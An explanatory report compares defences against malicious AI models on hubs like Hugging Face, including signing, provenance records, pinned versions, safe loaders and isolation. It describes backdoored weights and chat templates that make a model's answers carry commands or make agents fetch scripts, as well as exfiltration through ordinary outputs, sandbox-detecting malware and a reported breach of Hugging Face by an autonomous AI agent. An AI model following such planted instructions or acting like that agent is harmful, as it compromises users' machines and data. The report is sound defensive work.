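Google's site Kaggle has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during the upload, under the uploader's Kaggle account, and records the signature in Sigstore's log. Publishers upload models as before, which matters because few people take an extra step voluntarily.

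Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that without a signature, anyone who can upload to a repository can put another person's name on a commit. Publishers can prevent this by signing with GPG, an older encryption program, and storing the public key in their Hugging Face account. The site then marks the commit "Verified". Meiklejohn and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer than 2% of models used this. Unsigned commits are still normal, so a missing badge is weak evidence of forgery. Someone who took over the publisher's account could presumably also add their own key.

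The insurer can therefore require a signature when it downloads a model from NVIDIA or IBM, but it would probably have to ask the small lab to start signing.

### Records of how a model was made

For ordinary software, a provenance record typically names the source code, the build process and the machine that ran it. Many companies follow SLSA, a set of supply-chain security guidelines. A model's record needs different information because a model's behaviour comes mostly from data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends listing each data source with its version, origin and digest, the amount of text it supplied, and any processing before training. It also recommends a tamper-evident record of the proportions in which the developer mixed the sources, since changing the mixture changes the model.

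A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX, a widely used format for such lists, has a version for machine learning. If researchers find that a dataset or base model is malicious, a company with these lists can look up which of its models used it.

Whoever signs a provenance record could still be lying or mistaken. With ordinary software, outsiders can test the record by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical in continuous rebuilding tests.

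Nobody can routinely check that a large model came from the data its publisher claims. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run and require the training data, which publishers often keep secret. The result would probably differ anyway, because computers round their calculations, and small differences in hardware or in the order of the steps change the rounding. Researchers have worked on mathematical proofs that a model came from certain data, including proofs that keep the data private, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found no such system that had scaled to large models at a practical cost.

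Even compressing a finished model is hard to reproduce, which matters for the GGUF copies that volunteers publish. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression from the record alone. The GGUF format has no field for the software environment, and no model card fully described it.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They could reproduce one using only what the model cards disclosed. Seven of the eight came out identical on an ordinary PC processor once they added the number type the publisher had chosen for each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They also tried to recompute one publisher's calibration file, which guides the compression, from the text the publisher had used. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, so publishers would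 have to release that file and record its digest.

Their results suggest that better record-keeping could make compressed copies checkable, at least for recent versions of the software. A volunteer's signature on a GGUF file shows only that the volunteer made it. An exact rebuild would show that the file came from the original weights, and it would expose a backdoor the volunteer had added along the way. It would not expose weights that an attacker had prepared to turn malicious when compressed, because an honest rebuild would produce the same malicious file.

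### Four cases

| Case | Does the signature check pass? | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file after signing | No | The digest in the signed manifest |
| A lookalike publisher signs its own model | Yes, unless the user specifies who should have signed | Comparing the signer with the expected one |
| Someone infects the checkpoint before signing | Yes | An earlier signature, if the publisher made one before the infection |
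| An attacker signs with a stolen key | Yes | A digest recorded earlier, or the publisher noticing the signature in a public log |

If an intruder at the hub swaps one of Granite's four weight files, the new file's digest won't match the manifest, and the intruder cannot sign a new manifest without the key. It is easier to delete the signature. A user who accepts unsigned models from IBM would then see nothing wrong, so a missing signature has to count as a failure. Kliukovkin would also have the server refuse to start after any error in the check, including a crash of the checking program. An attacker who controls the storage could use this rule to keep the service offline, but Kliukovkin considers that the right trade-off.

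The intruder could also replace the checkpoint with an older version that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, or with a different model from the same publisher. The signature would be valid in both cases. Kliukovkin therefore recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer. Comparing the file's hash with a recorded digest also catches both substitutions.

A lookalike publisher signs its own model with its own key, so the signature is valid. The check is useful only if the user specifies the right signer, and a user who copies the signer's name from the lookalike's page will get a match. OpenSSF says that signing on Kaggle ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or a fake account, which is true for someone who already knows which account is Meta's. The insurer should get the signer's identity directly from the lab, store it once, and have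 its software use the stored copy.

Signing gives no protection if the checkpoint was already malicious when the publisher signed it. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds received validly signed updates that contained a backdoor. Google (2025) says its own claims for model signing hold only if nobody has compromised the systems that train the model.

Publishers can detect more tampering by signing checkpoints earlier. Different teams often handle different stages of a model's development, and an employee with write access could alter the checkpoint while it is stored between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the checkpoint after each stage and verifying it before the next. If an insider altered the weights after training, the check before release would then fail. A model that an attacker changed during training would still get a valid signature, so users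 would have to rely on safe formats, scanners and testing.

A stolen key also produces valid signatures. If the key is ordinary, the thief can sign a malicious model on their own computer, and the publisher may not learn of it until someone finds the model. The publisher then has to persuade every user to stop accepting the key. Doing so also casts doubt on the genuine models signed with it.

Stealing a temporary Sigstore key achieves little because its certificate expires within minutes. An attacker needs the publisher's account instead, and signing with it leaves an entry in the public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues rely on publishers to watch the log, so anyone who downloads the model before the publisher reacts is exposed.

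How much a thief gains also depends on which account does the signing. IBM's signatures come from IBM's own sign-in service, so a stolen Hugging Face token would let a thief upload a model but not sign it as IBM. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs whatever the account uploads, so a thief who controls the account would get a valid signature automatically. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), automated build systems can upload models without a stored token. An intruder who controls the build system could presumably still publish through it.

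If the insurer has recorded the digest of a model it approved, it can detect a malicious replacement because its digest will differ, even if the attacker signed it with a stolen key. But the insurer has no earlier digest for the lab's next version, so the signature may be the only thing it can check.

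## Which checks would have stopped the documented attacks?

Downloading models only from publishers the organisation already knows and using a fixed version of every file would together have stopped seven of the eight attacks in this section. Requiring a signature from a named publisher would have stopped the same seven, but few publishers sign their models yet.

The comparison covers seven checks that a company like the insurer could make before or while it loads a model.

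| Check | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Known publisher | Downloads only from hub accounts on its own approved list, and takes each account's name from the publisher's website |
| Pinned version | Requests the full commit identifier of the version it approved, and compares the files' digests with the ones it recorded |
| Required signer | Rejects any model without a valid signature from a signer it named in advance |
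| Safe format and loader | Uses Safetensors or GGUF weights, and loads any pickle file in weights-only mode with a current version of PyTorch |
| No repository code | Leaves `trust_remote_code` off |
| Scanner | Acts on the warnings that scanners gave at the time |
| Isolation | Loads the model on a machine that holds no secrets and cannot open outside connections |

In the next table, "stops" means the attacker's code or hidden instruction never takes effect. "Limits" means the attack can still begin but reaches fewer people or does less harm.

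| Attack | Known publisher | Pinned version | Required signer | Safe format and loader | No repository code | Scanner | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nullifAI | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Limits |
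| Mir2k's GGUF models | Stops | Limits | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| timdedid's GGUF models | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| ARTEX models | Stops | Does nothing | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Model Namespace Reuse | Does nothing | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Conversion service | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |

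The last two rows describe demonstrations, so their marks show whether each check would have stopped a real attacker using the same method. For the conversion service, that attacker would have put a Safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights into a genuine repository. HiddenLayer showed that this was possible but did not do it.

### Known publishers

In six of the eight attacks, the attacker published from an account the insurer would have had no reason to trust. If the insurer had taken the name of OpenAI's hub account from OpenAI's website, it would have avoided Open-OSS, the account that published the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer found that the attacker had copied the genuine description almost word for word, so reading the model's page would have helped much less.

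An approved list also blocks harmless uploaders, including the volunteers who convert popular models to GGUF. The insurer can make its own compressed copies from the publisher's original weights, but this takes computing time and someone has to repeat it for every new version. Home users who want an "uncensored" model, like the ones in the GGUF campaigns, however, usually cannot get it from the original publisher.

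The list is useful only if staff cannot get around it. If data scientists can download models from the hub straight to their laptops, one of them can download a fake one by mistake. The insurer could block the hub on its office network and let staff load models only from its internal registry.

An approved list does not stop Model Namespace Reuse, because the attacker takes over a name already on the list. It would not stop an attack through the conversion service either, because the harmful file would be in the publisher's own repository.

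### Pinned versions

Pinning a model to a full commit identifier stops Model Namespace Reuse, because a program that requests the old name with that identifier gets either the original files or nothing. In the attack on the conversion service, pinning would protect only users who pinned the model before the publisher accepted the harmful file. Anyone who first downloaded the model after that would approve and pin the harmful version.

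Pinning only ensures that the user keeps getting the same files, so it does not help if the first version is already malicious. Even this guarantee was of little use with the fake Privacy Filter, because its script fetched its command from outside the repository.

Pinning a version would have only partly protected users of Mir2k's models. A user who had pinned one from before 26 November 2026 would have kept the harmless template, but the model file already contained the Windows trojan, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). The trojan would have stayed on the user's disk but could not have run unless something else extracted and started it. A user who pinned the model after the template changed would have kept the malicious template.

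With pinning, somebody also has to decide when to move to a newer version, and until then the insurer misses the publisher's corrections. An update could bring in a tampered release, so the insurer should treat each update as a new model and repeat its other checks.

### Required signers

In theory, requiring a signature is the strongest single check in the table, but it works only if the user specifies in advance whose signature to accept. Mir2k could have signed its models with its own key, and software that accepted any valid signature would have accepted them. A program that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter.

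The same program would also reject a genuine OpenAI model that had no signature. The insurer can require signatures from NVIDIA and IBM, which sign their models, but requiring them from every publisher would rule out most of the models on the hub. For now, a signature is a reason to prefer one known publisher over another, and the insurer has to rely on pinning for unsigned models.

In the conversion service case, any earlier signature by the publisher would not cover the new file, so a check of the whole repository would fail. But a publisher who had accepted the file in good faith would probably sign the repository again, and the new signature would be valid.

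### Loader settings and models that need exceptions

Most users get the two loader checks without doing anything, because current versions of PyTorch and Transformers apply both by default. These checks would have protected many people who had not checked the publisher.

Wiz notes that the nullifAI code ran before the loader reached the damaged part of the file, but a restricted loader would have blocked the forbidden function before calling it. After unpacking the file by hand, the user would have had to load it with the restricted loader, because Python's ordinary pickle loader doesn't block forbidden functions.

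In the fake Qwen2 campaign, the malicious code was in Python files, so leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have stopped it but weights-only mode would not have. The separate fake Qwen2 model that halaali198 found in March 2026 used a pickle file, so weights-only mode would have stopped it but leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have. Someone looking for a small Qwen2 model could have come across either, so the insurer needs both settings.

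The ARTEX models used several routes at once, so the insurer would have needed all three of weights-only mode, restricted templates and a ban on repository code to stop them. ThreatRoundup notes that not every inference server restricts templates, so the insurer should check whether its own does before relying on the loader settings.

Neither setting would have protected people who followed the instructions in the fake Privacy Filter, because they ran the script themselves. Staff should treat any script in a model repository as they would a program from a stranger.

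Some useful models, such as DeepSeek-R1, need repository code. At the share that Siddiq and colleagues found, an insurer that brings in 50 models a year might encounter about one. Someone who knows Python can read the files once and copy the reviewed version into the internal registry. That is a reasonable amount of work for a company, though perhaps not for a researcher who tries ten new models a week. The setting that blocks repository code can also fail. Flaws in diffusers let this code run without permission until version 0.38.0, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, so the insurer also has to keep the library up to date.

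Weights-only mode refuses some old pickle files. If the insurer needs one of these models, it can convert the file to Safetensors once on an isolated machine, then delete the machine. Hugging Face's conversion service worked similarly but left an account token within reach of the code it loaded. The insurer should use a fresh machine for each file and keep all tokens off it. Malicious code could still alter the weights before the machine saves them, so this method suits only old files from known publishers.

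### Scanners

Scanners were the least effective of the seven checks. Hugging Face's scanners missed the nullifAI models that ReversingLabs reported, the fake Qwen2 models that Antipov describes, and the second ARTEX model, which had no pickle files to scan. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list despite the scanners.

A correct warning doesn't always protect people either. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model whose files collected environment variables and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but it was still publicly available when Ali reported it on 5 May.

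Most of the evidence about missed attacks comes from security companies with detection products of their own, which gives them a reason to point out other scanners' failures. The table also relies on these companies' analyses of what the malicious files did: Pluto Security's for the fake Qwen2 models, JFrog's for the ARTEX models, and HiddenLayer's for the fake Privacy Filter. If Pluto overlooked a version that used a pickle file, leaving repository code off would have limited that campaign but not stopped it. The accounts of missed files are more believable because halaali198, an individual researcher, saw the same thing with the other fake Qwen2 model.

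The description of the GGUF campaigns and the remedy both come from Düzgün, who published a scanner called gguf-radar along with the findings. It examines the template and any bytes after the weights without running anything, and it can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. According to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, it can also check a model from its web address, without first downloading several gigabytes. The scanner would presumably have flagged both campaigns, but Düzgün published it after finding them. Nobody has tested how well it works against an attacker who has studied it.

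A much simpler check, comparing the size of a model's weights with the size its configuration file implies, would have exposed several of the fakes. The insurer can do this in seconds, before anything loads. The configuration file of the model that halaali198 found described a network that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the supposed weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. The most popular fake Qwen2 model and the second ARTEX model contained no weights at all. The check would not have caught Mir2k or timdedid, whose models worked.

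### Isolation and outbound traffic

Isolation helps at least a little in every row of the table, because it does not depend on recognising that a model is malicious or knowing who published it. The insurer accepts that a malicious model may get through and minimises what the attacker can gain.

One way to do this is to split the work between two machines. The first has internet access and downloads the approved files, compares their digests, and copies them to the internal registry. It never loads a model, so code in a checkpoint cannot run there. The second machine loads the model from the registry, which it can read but not change. It has no passwords or tokens, and a firewall blocks every connection it tries to open. It can only answer requests from the insurer's own application.

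If a malicious checkpoint reaches the second machine, the reverse shell in a nullifAI model cannot connect to the attacker. The fake Privacy Filter's script cannot fetch its command, and the mining program from the fake Qwen2 models cannot reach the network that pays for mining. The ARTEX code finds no useful secrets and cannot send out what it does find. An agent running a timdedid model may try to download the script it was told to run, but the download fails.

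Isolating the model on a separate machine would have stopped Mir2k if employees read the model's answers on their laptops. The pasted command searches the laptop for a model file containing the trojan, which the laptop wouldn't have. The protection is partly luck, since the attacker could have written a command that downloaded the trojan instead.

To keep secrets off the machine, an operator has to delete any password files and also turn off the machine's cloud identity and cluster token, unless the model server needs them. The cloud or Kubernetes supplies these credentials automatically, and both Wiz's researchers and the ARTEX code went after them. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that credentials of this kind also let the July 2026 intruder spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

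Blocking a list of known bad addresses is the easiest rule for outbound traffic and the weakest. It would probably have missed the backdoors that Rapid7 analysed, because Cloudflare Tunnel hid the attacker's server. After the fake Privacy Filter attack, HiddenLayer advised blocking the addresses in its report and searching old records for connections to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This helps a company find machines that the attacker has already infected, but only after somebody has published the addresses.

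Allowing connections only to trusted sites is better, but Hugging Face is a trusted site for many model servers, and the ARTEX code sent its stolen data there. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an earlier case where a malicious JavaScript package sent stolen data to private Hugging Face datasets. Blocking uploads to the hub while allowing downloads, as ThreatRoundup recommends, takes a proxy that can read the requests, because uploads and downloads go to the same site over an encrypted connection. If an internal registry supplies the models, the server doesn't need to reach Hugging Face, and the firewall can block the site completely.

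The block also has to cover DNS, because the agent in *Model-as-a-Trojan* sent data out through the look-up system itself.

A container may not hold a determined attacker, because it shares the core of the operating system with its host machine. The person behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version that could escape from a container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, though giving it access to graphics cards takes more work.

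Isolation also leaves the model's normal inputs and outputs open. Malicious code on the insurer's isolated server could still read the customers' letters the server processes. It could then pass them to the attacker through the model's ordinary answers, as in Trail of Bits's demonstration, with no outgoing connection. A backdoor in the weights from the conversion service would still affect the answers, although it could not use an isolated machine to get further into the network.

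A trial run with no suspicious activity is not a reason to trust a model either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the program behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for debuggers, sandboxes and four common kinds of virtual machine. Malware that finds one of these can do nothing. If the insurer tests a model in isolation, sees no suspicious activity and then moves it to an ordinary laptop, the malware may run there.

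Isolation mostly inconveniences the people who use the models. Data scientists want to install packages from the internet and work with real data in the same notebook. An agent that sends emails or edits files needs some outside access. The insurer can give agents a separate account with narrow permissions and require a person to approve their commands. ThreatRoundup advises keeping agents that can run commands off any machine with real accounts on it and using a throwaway virtual machine instead.

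Jeremy Powell, chief information security officer at the log management company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", meaning limits on outbound traffic, divided networks and careful handling of credentials. The table partly supports his view, since isolation has some effect in every row, but it never prevents the attack from starting.

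### How the joint guidance compares

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. They recommend most of the checks in the table: trusted publishers, digests and signatures, a registry of approved versions, safe formats, weights-only loading and scanners.

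They agree closely with the evidence from the attacks on several points. They call trusted sources a simple and effective way to reduce risk but warn that this does not remove it, which fits the evidence that checking the source stops six attacks and fails on two. In the part on data, they warn that digests and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication. They also tell organisations to assess scanners for themselves, because the scanners' effectiveness "can be hard to verify".

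The agencies say that safe formats and loaders "rarely have significant downsides" and should be used where possible. This is fair for mainstream language models but less so for organisations that depend on older image or speech models. However, safe formats fully stop only one of the eight attacks, so a company that followed only this advice would have remained exposed to most of the 2026 campaigns.

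The guidance does not fully address the methods used in those campaigns. It warns that attackers can add malicious code to components that come with a model, but does not mention chat templates or the setting that allows repository code. It also does not recommend limiting outbound traffic from the machines that load models. The agencies advise keeping outside training data on isolated systems until someone has tested it, but they do not give the same advice for models. Quarantining models in the same way would fill the largest gap.

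The agencies also recommend testing a model's performance, which would have worked against Mir2k after 26 November, when every answer began with a command, but not against the version from two days earlier. They suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malware hidden in its weights, but Mir2k's trojan was outside the weights, and the altered template could survive both treatments.

### The smallest useful set

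An approved list of publishers stops six of the eight attacks, and pinning stops a seventh, Model Namespace Reuse. No pair of checks stops more unless it includes signatures, which the insurer cannot yet require from most publishers. Adding isolation also reduces the harm from the conversion service. For a company that uses a few dozen models a year, these three checks and the default loader settings are a sensible minimum.

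An individual who wants models from unfamiliar accounts needs different checks, because an approved list would rule those models out. The default loader settings would have stopped nullifAI and the fake Qwen2 models, as well as the ARTEX models on software that restricts templates. They would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter or the two GGUF campaigns, all of which needed a person or an agent to act.

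Checking the chat template would have stopped both GGUF campaigns. ThreatRoundup suggests giving the program a reviewed template instead of using the one inside the model file. Pillar Security, whose researchers demonstrated the attack, says that anyone who reads a template can spot the added conditions, but that people do not yet treat templates as code that affects security. In January 2026, the company counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face with about 2,600 distinct templates among them, so a reviewer would see the same templates repeatedly. The insurer doesn't need to understand a template if it can compare the text with the original publisher's version.

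Waiting to use new models would also have helped. Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX repositories on the day they appeared and the GGUF models within about a week of the first upload. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter when it was less than a day old. A company that only used models at least a month old would have avoided all of these, though the fake Qwen2 campaign lasted more than a month. The delay works only because other people download new models sooner and some of them look for malware.

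Attackers will adapt to whichever checks become common, and some checks are much easier to get around than others. An attacker can upload a file to a test account, see what Hugging Face's scanners report, and try again. It is also easy to move malicious code from a pickle to a Python file, as in the second ARTEX model. Getting past an approved list is harder, because the attacker has to steal a publisher's token or find an abandoned account name that the victim still uses. To get past a pinned digest, the attacker has to alter the file before the victim first approves it.

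The approved list does so well in the table partly because few companies seem to use one. Fake accounts were enough for the attackers of 2026, so they didn't need to break into real ones. If most companies started checking publishers, more attackers would presumably try to take over publishers' accounts, and the insurer would depend more on pinned versions, safe loaders and isolation.
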